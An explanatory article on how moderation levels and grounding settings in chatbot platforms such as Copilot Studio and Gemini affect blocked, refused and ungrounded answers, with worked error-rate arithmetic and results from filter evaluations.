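# How content-moderation and grounding settings affect the accuracy and safety of deployed chatbots

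## What do a chatbot's moderation and grounding settings control?

A chatbot usually combines a language model with filters that screen messages for harmful content and search tools that fetch documents for the model to draw on. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write more text. The vendor, the company that supplies the model or the chatbot platform, builds these parts and chooses their default settings. The deployer, the organisation that configures a chatbot and offers it to customers or staff, can change some of those settings. The deployer chooses the moderation level, which is how strictly the system filters harmful content. The grounding setting determines whether the chatbot may answer when no document or web page supports the answer.

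Moderation settings deal with whether a text is harmful, and grounding settings with whether its sources support it. A harm filter therefore won't catch a wrong statement about a shop's opening hours, and a source can support an insult. People easily confuse the two settings because making either one stricter means the chatbot gives fewer answers.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots with little or no programming, offers both settings. Microsoft calls these chatbots "agents". They can run on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to the product's *Application Card*.

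### One question, step by step

Suppose an online pharmacy has built a chatbot in Copilot Studio and given it two knowledge sources, the pharmacy's public website and a set of uploaded product leaflets. A customer asks whether the pharmacy stocks 500 mg paracetamol tablets for adults, which it does, and then types, "How many is too many?"

The harm filter checks the message first. This filter is a classifier, a program separate from the main model that sorts text into categories, and it can block a message or an answer that it scores as harmful. Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers* lists hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm among the filter's categories in Copilot Studio. Either a careful patient or a person in danger might type what the pharmacy's customer typed, so the filter might block it. This example assumes that the message passes.

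Copilot Studio rewrites a user's question before searching, adding context from the last ten turns of the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Enhance AI responses by using Retrieval Augmented Generation*. "How many is too many?" is too vague to search for on its own, but it might become "maximum daily dose paracetamol 500 mg adults". In Microsoft's example, a question about worldwide trends in electric vehicle sales becomes "latest global electric vehicle sales statistics 2025". If the rewriting attaches the question to the wrong product, the chatbot may answer something the customer never asked, even if every later step works perfectly.

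In the next step, retrieval, the system fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input. Copilot Studio runs the rewritten query against every source and keeps the top three results from each, so the pharmacy's model receives at most six results. If the right leaflet ranks fourth, the model never receives it. The system also screens search results for harmful content and ignores those that violate its rules. This screen could conceivably exclude a passage on overdose symptoms, even though the pharmacy uploaded the leaflet itself.

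The model then drafts an answer from the retrieved passages, follows any instructions the deployer has written about tone or scope, and adds citations.

Microsoft lists several checks on sources, including a grounding check, "provenance checks" and a comparison of semantic similarity (how close two texts are in meaning). It publishes little about how each one works, beyond saying that the system checks results for proper citations and relevance to the question. Its article on public websites lists these checks before the summary, while its article on retrieval puts "grounding validation" after it, along with the removal of incorrect information. The system may well run checks at both points. The order matters because a check that runs before drafting can test only the passages, so catching a sentence that the model added on its own requires a check on the finished draft.

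Finally, the harm filter runs again, now on the answer. If it finds nothing harmful, the customer reads that adults should take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, with a link to the leaflet.

### Where each setting acts

The moderation level changes the harm filter but not the search. In Copilot Studio, the levels run from Lowest to Highest, and each corresponds to a threshold, the score at which the filter acts. According to Microsoft, the lowest level yields the most answers, some of which may be harmful, while the highest applies a stricter filter and yields fewer answers. The deployer can set a level for the whole chatbot and override it for a single topic, a part of the conversation designed for one kind of question. The pharmacy could use a strict level in general and a looser one for a topic about overdoses.

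Microsoft's description of the harm check includes no test of accuracy. Yet Microsoft warns in a troubleshooting article, without giving a reason, that a lower moderation level might lead to answers that are "less accurate or relevant".

Copilot Studio's grounding setting is called "Allow ungrounded responses", formerly "Use general knowledge". General knowledge is what the model retained from its training. Turning the setting on loosens the requirement for citations. According to a Microsoft support article, a chatbot with both knowledge sources and general knowledge uses them together and falls back on the model when the sources don't contain an answer. Turning the setting off is the closest Copilot Studio comes to a grounded-only mode, in which the chatbot should decline to answer when its sources don't support an answer.

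In a small test, Keima (2026), in *[Copilot Studio] Tried Generating Insights from Aggregated Numbers*, built an agent with no documents or tools, switched off both ungrounded responses and web search, and asked it for the tallest mountain in Japan. The agent replied that it had found no useful information. After Keima switched ungrounded responses back on, the agent answered Mt. Fuji.

When ungrounded responses are switched off, the system blocks any response from a turn in which the agent used no knowledge source or tool, according to the Microsoft documentation that Keima quotes. The rule doesn't take the contents of the answer into account. Text that a user pastes into the chat does not count as a source, so Keima had to leave ungrounded responses on when asking the agent to comment on company figures supplied in the message itself. Even when the agent does use a source, its answer can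 still include general knowledge. According to Microsoft's documentation, switching the setting off "doesn't guarantee that the agent never uses general knowledge". A Microsoft support article describes a customer whose agent kept mixing learned knowledge into its answers after the customer had restricted it to a specified source.

Web Search is a separate setting. When it is on and a question might benefit from the web, the system searches every public website that Bing indexes, along with any sites the deployer has named, and mixes the two sets of results. Answers can still carry citations, but these may link to any of those public websites. In Classmethod's *[Copilot Studio] I tried answer based on files in Knowledge*, an agent asked about a company's profit margin with Web Search off referred only to the uploaded Word file.

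A deployer who wants answers only from its own documents therefore has to turn off both ungrounded responses and Web Search. If the pharmacy turned off ungrounded responses but left Web Search on, its chatbot could cite a stranger's blog for a dose, and the answer would count as grounded.

### Grounded, ungrounded and true

An answer is grounded when the retrieved material supports its claims, and ungrounded when it rests only on what the model learned in training. Vendors also use "grounding" for the process meant to produce grounded answers. Microsoft uses the word to mean providing a model with relevant data, and Google writes that grounding "tethers" a model's output to the data. A model may receive the right document and still write a sentence that the document does not support, so some systems add a groundedness check, an automatic test of whether the retrieved material supports a drafted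 answer.

Microsoft says the Copilot Studio system "doesn't perform an accuracy check", so an error in a chosen source may reach users.

Suppose the pharmacy's web page on paracetamol has a typo and tells adults to leave two hours between doses, instead of the four in the manufacturer's leaflet. The chatbot retrieves the page, repeats "two hours" and links to the page. This answer is a grounded falsehood, and a groundedness check would pass it because the page supports the claim.

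Suppose an American visitor asks whether paracetamol is the same drug as acetaminophen. It is, and almost any current model can answer correctly from training. But if neither the website nor the leaflets mention the American name, the correct answer is an ungrounded truth, and a chatbot in grounded-only mode should withhold it. Withholding it matters because a visitor who doesn't know that both products contain the same drug could take both and double the dose.

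### Block, refusal and decline

A chatbot can fail to answer a user in three ways. In a block, the harm filter stops the user's message or the chatbot's answer. In a refusal, the model doesn't answer because of its training or because the deployer's instructions exclude the subject. In a decline, the system doesn't answer because it finds no source to support an answer.

Microsoft's *Mission 06*, a training exercise for agent builders, divides the cases similarly and describes what the user sees in each.

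| | What stops the answer | What the user typically sees | What the deployer can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The harm filter | A "ContentFiltered" error, the deployer's own message, or no explanation | The moderation level |
| Refusal | The model | A polite sentence that it cannot help with this | The instructions, or the choice of model |
| Decline | The lack of a supporting source | A request to rephrase, and eventually a handover to a person | The sources, the grounding setting, Web Search |

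People in the field use these terms more loosely. For instance, Microsoft writes that the agent "blocks" a response when ungrounded responses are off, although the reason is unrelated to harm. In the terms used here, Keima's agent declined to name Mt. Fuji.

A chatbot's safety system can also block either the prompt or the response. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that, in the programming interface for its Gemini models, a blocked prompt means the model never produced an answer, whereas a blocked response means the system erased one. The result is the same for the user, but the difference helps a deployer find the fault, because a blocked prompt points to the customer's wording and a blocked response may point to the retrieved documents.

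### What the settings leave in place

Turning the moderation level down to its minimum does not expose users to a model without restraints, and several other layers stay where they were:

- The model's own safety training. Vendors train models to refuse certain requests, and a looser filter does not alter the model. This layer is imperfect as well: Google acknowledges that its Gemini models, though designed with safety in mind, can still produce harmful responses.
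- The vendor's standing instructions. Microsoft adds text to the model's input to steer it towards safe output, a technique it calls metaprompting.
- The deployer's instructions. In *Mission 06* the learner sets one topic of a recruitment agent to medium moderation and forbids content about age, race and other protected characteristics. Asked for a candidate's age, the agent should politely refuse. The moderation level plays no part in that refusal.
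- Protections outside the deployer's control. Google always filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, whatever the deployer chooses. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, an administrator can allow users to switch off the harm filter for a conversation, but Microsoft keeps its protections for copyright and images active, together with its defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a message or document to hijack the chatbot.

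Microsoft is less explicit about which protections are fixed in Copilot Studio. It applies moderation policies to every request that involves generative AI. These policies cover copyright, prompt injection and "jailbreaking" (trying to persuade a model to ignore its rules). Microsoft also warns that its filters "aren't foolproof".

The grounding setting leaves the harm filter in place too. Every answer still has to pass the second harm check, whether it draws on general knowledge or cites a source for every sentence.

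### Why a missing answer is hard to trace

In the pharmacy example, the chatbot might answer the customer's question about tablets with only "I'm not sure how to help with that. Can you try rephrasing?" The harm filter may have stopped the message, or the leaflet may have ranked fourth in the search results, too low to be used. The customer can't tell which happened, and often the pharmacy can't either.

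Microsoft's troubleshooting article covers this message for agents that draw on SharePoint, its document store for organisations. The possible causes include a search with no results, a user without permission to read the file, a faulty login configuration, a file over the size limit, and moderation. A missing permission produces no error, so the file seems to the user not to exist. When moderation stops a generated answer, the agent doesn't respond or indicate that moderation was the cause. The event appears in a log only if the deployer has connected the agent to Azure Application Insights, a separate monitoring service.

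This fits poorly with the visible "ContentFiltered" error in *Mission 06*, and behaviour seems to depend on which part of the agent the filter acts in. An error also may not mean that the same prompt will be blocked every time. Arslan (2026), in *How can I view or log user conversation errors (ContentFiltered)*, reported that a user had received the error from an agent in February 2026, but when Arslan sent the same prompt, the agent answered normally. The report doesn't give a cause. One possible explanation, based on the pipeline, is that the same words after a different conversation can produce a different rewritten query, different documents and a different draft, so the second harm check scores a different text.

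Deployers sometimes hide the error, which is the remaining clue that a filter blocked the exchange. *Mission 06* teaches them to replace it with a courteous message, such as a reminder to follow appropriate hiring practices. That is kinder to the user, but the user may well mistake the filter's block for a refusal by the model.

Asking users to rephrase makes sense after a failed search. It doesn't help a user who lacks permission to read the file, and after a block it encourages users to look for wording the filter won't catch. According to Microsoft, if the agent still has no answer after two such requests, it starts transferring the conversation to a person.

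The deployer hears only that the chatbot does not answer, and may well loosen the wrong setting. Lowering the pharmacy's moderation level will not bring back a leaflet that ranked fourth in the search. For testing, Microsoft advises switching off every knowledge source except one and then changing the moderation level, which at least separates a filter problem from a search problem. Google gives programmers more information. The Gemini interface returns the reason for a block and, for a blocked answer, identifies the harm category responsible. The deployer decides whether to tell the user.

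## How does a moderation level decide what to block, and how often is it wrong?

A harm filter usually gives a message one or two scores for each kind of harm it covers. The moderation level sets the threshold for blocking, so two chatbots that run the same filter at different levels can treat the same message differently. No level avoids mistakes. A stricter level misses fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones, and where harmful messages are rare, most of what a strict filter blocks may be harmless.

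### From text to score to block

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter for its Gemini models looks for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. It gives the text a probability score between 0 and 1 for each category and sorts that score into one of four bands (negligible, low, medium or high). The deployer chooses which bands to block. "Block few" stops only text in the high band, "Block some" adds the medium band, and "Block most" adds the low band.

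Google published the scores of a response that its filter blocked. The response scored 0.95 for dangerous content, which is in the high band, and between 0.11 and 0.23 in the other categories, which is negligible. One category is enough for a block, so every level except "Off" would have blocked this response.

In another of Google's samples, the code instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The answer scores 0.72 for harassment, which is in the medium band, and almost zero for everything else. The code sets the strictest threshold in every category, so the answer is blocked. At "Block few", the user would have received the list. The block doesn't seem to protect anyone, since the insults are aimed only at the universe.

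Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers who build on language models, uses the same four harm categories as Copilot Studio. Its classifier grades each text as safe, low, medium or high, and safe text always passes. An older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, explains that a deployer can set a separate threshold for each category and can treat users' messages differently from the model's answers. For example, a pharmacy could let customers write fairly freely about self-harm while holding the chatbot's answers to a strict standard.

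### Probability and severity

A score can measure how likely a text is to be harmful or how severe the harm would be, and the two often differ. A filter might classify "you useless idiot" as harassment with near certainty, even though the harm is slight. It might give a much less certain result for a vague question about mixing chemicals, where the harm could be severe if the question is about a weapon.

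Google's *Safety settings* uses two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up", to illustrate the difference between how likely content is to be unsafe and how severe it is. The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe. The Gemini interface described there blocks content based on probability alone, so a threshold could block the first sentence and allow the second.

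For requests sent from a program, Google's cloud interface by default blocks a text if either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen band. The web console uses only probability, so a deployer who tries out a level there and then sets the same level in code may get more blocks than the trial suggested. In the sample response about dangerous content, the hate speech scores were 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low). At the strictest threshold, the combined method would have blocked that response for hate speech, but the probability-only method would not have.

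The bands also don't show when a score is close to a cutoff. In Google's samples, a severity of 0.28 counts as low and 0.31 as medium, so a small change in wording could move a text into a different band.

Microsoft's bands in Foundry grade severity, and its definitions place some text that most people would consider harmless in the lower bands. The low band for self-harm includes someone who describes struggling with thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The low band for hate includes text that defends an identity group, as well as slurs quoted in dictionaries and research papers. The low band for sexual content includes medical prescriptions and diagnoses, so a filter that blocks this band could stop a customer from asking the pharmacy about erectile dysfunction. Neutral historical references to the Holocaust are in the medium band for violence.

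At Foundry's strictest threshold, even a perfect classifier would block all of these. The deployer can change the threshold, and a chatbot for history students would need the loosest one to discuss the Holocaust freely. Even that is hard to predict, because Microsoft also lists history, education and medicine among the contexts in which a text about violence or sex may count as safe.

### "High" can mean strict or loose

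Copilot Studio's levels set how strict the filter is, so a high level blocks a lot. Foundry's thresholds set the mildest harm the filter acts on, so "High" blocks only the worst content and "Low" blocks nearly everything the classifier labels as harmful.

| Product | Strictest setting | Loosest setting short of off |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Highest | Lowest |
| Microsoft Foundry | Low | High |
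| Gemini, set in code | Block low and above | Block only high |
| Gemini, set in the cloud console | Block most | Block few |

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry reverses the labels for its strictest and least strict thresholds. Its table describes "Low", which flags content of low severity and higher, as the "least restrictive setting", and "High", which flags only the most severe content, as the "most restrictive". The older Azure guide correctly describes filtering low, medium and high severity together as the strictest configuration.

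A deployer who moves a chatbot from Copilot Studio to Foundry and keeps the setting at "High" would replace a strict filter with the loosest one available. The safest approach is to look up the mildest content the setting blocks rather than rely on its name. The default setting is also worth checking because it varies by vendor.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 are harmful. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any filter. At a strict level, the filter catches 95% of harmful messages and blocks 3% of harmless ones. At a loose level, it catches 70% and blocks 0.2%.

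| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 475 | 350 |
| Harmful messages missed | 25 | 150 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 2,985 | 199 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 14% | 64% |

The strict level stops 125 more harmful messages but also blocks 2,786 more harmless ones. About six out of seven of its blocks are mistakes, because the 3% false-block rate applies to 99,500 harmless messages, while the 95% catch rate applies to only 500 harmful ones.

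The share of blocks that are correct, which statisticians call precision, follows from three numbers:

share correct = (h × c) ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × b)

Here h is the share of all messages that are harmful, c is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and b is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. For the strict level this gives 0.00475 ÷ (0.00475 + 0.02985), or about 14%. Keeping the same two filters and changing only h has a dramatic effect:

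| Harmful messages | Correct blocks, strict | Correct blocks, loose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 14% | 64% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.6% | 15% |

In many test sets for filters, about half the examples are harmful, as in the top row. If a filter that looks excellent on such a test set is used at an online pharmacy, where nearly everyone is asking about tablets and deliveries, most of the messages it blocks may be harmless.

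None of this makes the loose level better. That depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of filters, writes the average cost per message as:

cost = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

In this formula, π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-block rate, Miss is the share of harmful messages missed, and λ is the number of false blocks that would be as bad as one miss. With the invented figures, the strict level becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 22, which is the 2,786 extra false blocks divided by the 125 extra catches. Few deployers would accept 22 annoyed customers for each extra harmful message stopped if those messages are mostly swear words, but many would accept far more if they are requests for help with a suicide.

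Hu applied the formula to several general-purpose models acting as filters. When no more than 5% of content was harmful and misses and false alarms counted equally, OLMo-2-7B scored best, even though it missed 54% of harmful texts. When misses counted ten times as much, models that missed less did better. A filter that misses many harmful texts can therefore be the best choice when harmful content is rare and the harm is mild.

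Wrongful blocks cluster on sensitive subjects, so most customers may never see one, while a worried parent asking about an accidental overdose may see several. If the errors fell at random, a customer who sent ten harmless messages would have a 26% chance of at least one block at an error rate of 3% per message, compared with 2% at the loose level. Copilot Studio also checks the answer for harm, which gives the filter a second chance to catch harm but also to block a harmless exchange.

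### How often filters are wrong in tests

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring what a moderation level does by running one filter, Qwen3Guard, at two levels. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode flags controversial text, while its loose mode lets it pass. The test set contained 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 harmless ones, including some that fall in a grey area.

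The filter caught about 86% of the harmful requests in strict mode and about 50% in loose mode, based on calculations from the published scores and counts. It also flagged 29.3% of the harmless requests in strict mode, compared with 5.9% in loose mode.

The same change added far fewer false positives when the filter judged the model's answers. Strict mode flagged 6.4% of harmless answers and caught about 71% of harmful ones, while loose mode flagged 1.7% and caught about 50%. The filter may make fewer of these errors on answers because a full answer gives it more information than a short question does. This difference is a reason to set separate thresholds for questions and answers where the product allows it.

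Ovalle and colleagues work for Reflection, the company that makes Iris Content Guard, and their filter performed best in most comparisons. Their results still show diminishing returns as a filter gets stricter. When Iris was set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones. Doubling that limit to 10% raised the catch rate to 88.6%. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 88.3% of requests related to grooming but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

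A threshold works well only if the scores are spread out. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a filter, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit but 46.6% at the 5% limit. Such models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so many clear catches and many false alarms have almost the same score. Raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removes those catches. A deployer offered several levels might find only a couple of them usable.

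Hu's comparison covered four specialised filters on six public test sets, each with about 200 texts, half of them harmful. The averages differ widely:

| Filter | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

WildGuard and Aegis may look better in the table than they are, because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. Even so, WildGuard made fewer errors of both kinds than Aegis, so choosing a better filter can reduce both, while adjusting the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

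The general-purpose models in Hu's comparison flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts across all seven of Hu's sets. Its verdicts also depended on trivial details of the prompt: when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", its false-alarm rate on one set fell from 97% to 33%. The models in the comparison were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025. The newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged only 9.7% of harmless texts but still missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

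Wu, Chen and colleagues (August 2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 filters on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 43% of them harmless. PolyGuard-8B had the most balanced record on prompts, blocking 9.1% of harmless ones and missing 9.6% of harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the most balanced record on the models' answers, blocking 14.8% of harmless ones and missing 10.6% of harmful ones.

#### Commercial services

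Most deployers use the filter their vendor supplies, and the evidence on those filters is older. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. They tested only hate speech, using data sets split equally between hateful and harmless text. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on stereotypes and hints. Each pair in the table gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

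| Service | Civil Comments | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9% / 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55% |

Every service missed implicit hate more often than explicit hate, and OpenAI's and Perspective's missed more than half of the implicit hate. Google's service rarely missed explicit hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless comments. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors, because the services were often better at ranking texts from least to most hateful than at separating hateful texts from harmless ones.

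These figures don't describe the filters inside today's chatbot products. The Microsoft service in the study is older than Foundry's filter, and the Google service is separate from Gemini's filter. The texts were also online posts, some generated for research, and people write differently to a pharmacy's chatbot.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested services closer to current chatbots. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells its own filter and included it in the comparison. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 1.000 on harmless prompts that look harmful and 0.010 on a set of harmful requests. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.938 and 0.922 on the same two sets. But Bedrock scored only 0.112 on a popular collection of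 harmless ChatGPT prompts, where Microsoft's filter scored 0.995.

Microsoft's very low score may partly reflect the kinds of harm its filter doesn't cover. A filter with categories for hate, sex, violence and self-harm has no category for a request for help with fraud, so a stricter level doesn't help. Hu found a similar problem with ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harmful texts in a test set that defined harm more broadly.

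### The harmless text that filters block

Many false blocks come from words that often appear in harmful text. Hartmann and colleagues read 928 harmless texts that the commercial services had flagged and sorted them by apparent cause. For Microsoft's service, the largest category, at 27%, was neutral sentences that seemed to be flagged only because they named a social group. For Google's, 35% were descriptive statements, such as factual remarks about a minority. Slurs in harmless contexts made up 23% of Perspective's false flags and 16% of Amazon's and Microsoft's.

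Counter-speech, which argues against hate and often repeats it, accounted for 6% to 9% of false flags at every service. Some services also flagged slurs that a group has reclaimed. In Hu's test, two models flagged someone's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing.

Moderation models also commonly flag innocent questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, a widely used test set, deliberately includes such questions. (An invented example is "How do I kill the mould in my bathroom?") Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in Hu's comparison, flagged 28% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 6% of the harmless texts in a set of ordinary online dialogue.

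The same reliance on vocabulary also causes filters to miss harmful content. Hartmann and colleagues found that words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" led services to pass hateful sentences. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B passed a statement with no slurs or swear words that said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. A strict level tuned to vocabulary could block a complaint about an insult and still allow a politely worded insult.

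### Why test results don't carry over to a live chatbot

In principle, the share of harmful messages in a test set affects only precision and scores built on it, such as F1. Catch rates and false-block rates should stay the same if the kinds of messages do, but different test sets rarely contain the same kinds of messages.

Researchers fill test sets with harmless texts that are hard to classify, because easy ones reveal little, but real users mostly send easy ones. *PGuard* (2026) reports results for both kinds of text from the developers' own tests of several versions of a filter. On XSTest and a similar set of harmless prompts, the versions blocked 6% to 15% of prompts on average. On harmless text from real traffic, they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers.

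That is a considerable improvement, but a 3.7% error rate would still block about 3,700 of 99,500 harmless messages. The 3% assumed for the strict filter in the invented example is therefore not exaggerated.

The definition of harmful also varies between test sets. In Hu's comparison, ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of harmless texts but missed half of the harmful ones. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the ShieldGemma models blocked harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text. Ovalle and colleagues discarded 16% of the requests in four public test sets because, according to both of the models they used as judges, the original labels conflicted with the team's own policy.

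Some of the decisions counted as errors were correct. When Hartmann and colleagues reread the texts counted as false flags, they judged 2% to 13% of them hateful, depending on the service. They also judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not hateful. If careful readers can't agree on the right answer, a measured error rate of a few per cent may be due as much to the labels as to the filter's mistakes.

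Small test sets can't measure small error rates either. Each of Hu's six sets has about 100 harmless texts, so one false flag changes the rate by about one percentage point. A filter that blocks 0.2% of harmless messages would probably flag none of the texts in one set, and would have about a 30% chance of flagging none of the 600 in all six. Such a test can rule out a very inaccurate filter, but it can't distinguish a false-block rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, a difference of about 100 blocked messages in every 100,000 harmless ones.

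Many test sets also contain single messages, without the earlier conversation or the retrieved documents that some filters evaluate alongside the text. A filter needs the earlier conversation to classify the pharmacy customer's "How many is too many?" For these reasons, Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat the default threshold as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

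### Unequal errors across groups, dialects and languages

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups of people. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's Natural Language service on 400 texts about Jewish people from one data set, and half of the texts were hateful. The service flagged 385, which must have included at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, so for this group it did little more than detect the topic.

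To check whether the group names themselves were the cause, the researchers changed only the name in a sentence, for instance from a majority group to a minority one, and compared the scores. Most minority names raised the hate score. "Gay" had the strongest effect, adding 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. But names for Latin American people often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

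A customer might ask a pharmacy's chatbot whether a Muslim patient can take antibiotics while fasting. The question mentions a religion because the answer depends on it. If the filter slightly raises a question's score for containing the word "Muslim", it is more likely to block this question than one about taking antibiotics on an empty stomach.

Over-blocking doesn't give these groups better protection. On a data set of implicit hate, Microsoft's older service did no better than chance at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones for texts about LGBTQIA+ people, though it did noticeably better for texts about women. When the scores don't separate harmful from harmless text, no threshold can, so a stricter level blocks more of the group's own harmless messages and a looser one lets through more abuse of the group.

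Dialect is harder to assess. Hartmann and colleagues attributed between 5% and 7% of false flags to dialects at four of the services, and 1% at Google's. These shares don't measure how likely a speaker of African-American English is to trigger a false flag. If only a small part of the data was in dialect, a 7% share could reflect a high error rate. Newer comparisons do little to settle this, since Hu doesn't break the results down by group or dialect.

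Microsoft trained and tested its Foundry text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy and false-block rates may vary in other languages. A pharmacy with many customers who speak Polish or Arabic therefore can't rely on English results, and the tests by Hu and by Ovalle and colleagues used only English.

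Filters don't always do best in English, however. Wu and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 filters they tested had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. PolyGuard-8B, for example, scored 93% in Chinese and 91% in English. The researchers sampled the prompts for each language separately, so the Chinese ones may have been easier. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69% in English but only 57% in Chinese. A deployer serving customers in both languages could therefore get noticeably different protection in each from the same moderation level.

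## What happens in use when moderation is strict, loose or switched off?

A filter's error rates alone don't show what users will experience, because the model behind the filter also refuses many harmful requests. In tests of whole chatbots, a strict filter removes both harmful and useful answers. The useful ones are often about medicine, crime or history, where people have good reasons to mention suicide, sex or violence. A loose filter adds little harm if the model reliably refuses harmful requests, but a lot if it doesn't. Neither setting makes a chatbot's answers more accurate.

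### The same answers with the filter off and on

Few published studies compare the same model with and without its filter. The most detailed is *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft and Goodfire, an AI research company. The team used 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Trained annotators had written the prompts for the purpose, and about half were harmful. The team sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the filter switched off and recorded the answer. It then worked out what the user would have seen if Microsoft's filter had checked the prompts, the answers or both, at a threshold that blocks content of medium or high severity.

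Annotators judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was relevant. An answer counted as useful if it reached the user, was harmless and addressed the prompt.

| What the filter checked | Useful answers shown | Harmful answers shown | Conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,175 | 46 | 0 |
| Answers only | 1,071 | 30 | 120 |
| Prompts only | 598 | 16 | 622 |
| Prompts and answers | 573 | 12 | 651 |

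Checking both prompts and answers stopped 34 of the 46 harmful answers but also removed 602 of the 1,175 useful ones. In 586 of the 651 blocked conversations the prompt was harmful, and the team counted a model's refusal as useful if it dealt with the particular request, so many of the lost answers were probably considerate refusals that the filter replaced with a standard notice. Blocking the other 65 conversations was a more serious loss, because they began with harmless prompts, about a tenth of all those in the test.

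Checking only the answers preserved far more of the useful ones, because the models had already handled most of the harmful prompts safely. But the user has to wait until the filter has checked the whole answer. The check also comes too late to stop anything a chatbot does before it replies, such as sending an email.

The team repeated the calculation at the filter's other two thresholds. With both checks on, the filter blocked 26% of conversations at the loosest threshold, 52% at the middle one and 70% at the strictest. The unfiltered models gave seven high-severity answers. The published rates imply that, at the loosest threshold, a filter checking only answers would have let all seven through while blocking about 22 others. Seven answers are too few for a general conclusion, but a deployer shouldn't assume that the loosest threshold reliably stops the most severe content.

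Ordinary users send far fewer harmful prompts than this test contained. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 messages from two days of live traffic, and with both checks on, the filter blocked only about 0.15% of conversations. According to an automatic grader, roughly four-fifths of the blocked conversations began with a harmless message. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the messages to confirm this, but such a high share is expected when harmful messages are rare.

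### Work that strict settings interrupt

Researchers who use language models on medical text have run into content filters for years, because doctors routinely write about bodies, injuries and suicide. In *MedAlign* (2023), a test built from clinicians' questions about patient records, the filter on Microsoft's Azure service kept at least one version of GPT-4 from answering 44 of 303 questions. One phrase that triggered the filter was "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", which describes a baby's difficulty with breastfeeding.

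Other medical studies report lower rates of blocking. Azure's filter blocked three of 200 emergency-department notes in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), Google's safety system stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from labelling 14 of 600 texts about mental-health crises. Losing about 2% of texts may be tolerable in a study, where the researchers notice the gap, but it's more worrying in a clinic if the missing notes are about patients at risk.

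Filters can also block denials of self-harm. A psychiatrist who asks about suicidal thoughts has to record the answer even when it is no. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Müller (2025) described a transcription product for psychiatrists in which the filter blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions". Müller had already loosened the filter as far as the service allowed. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter is deliberately conservative about self-harm and that the company grants narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical systems.

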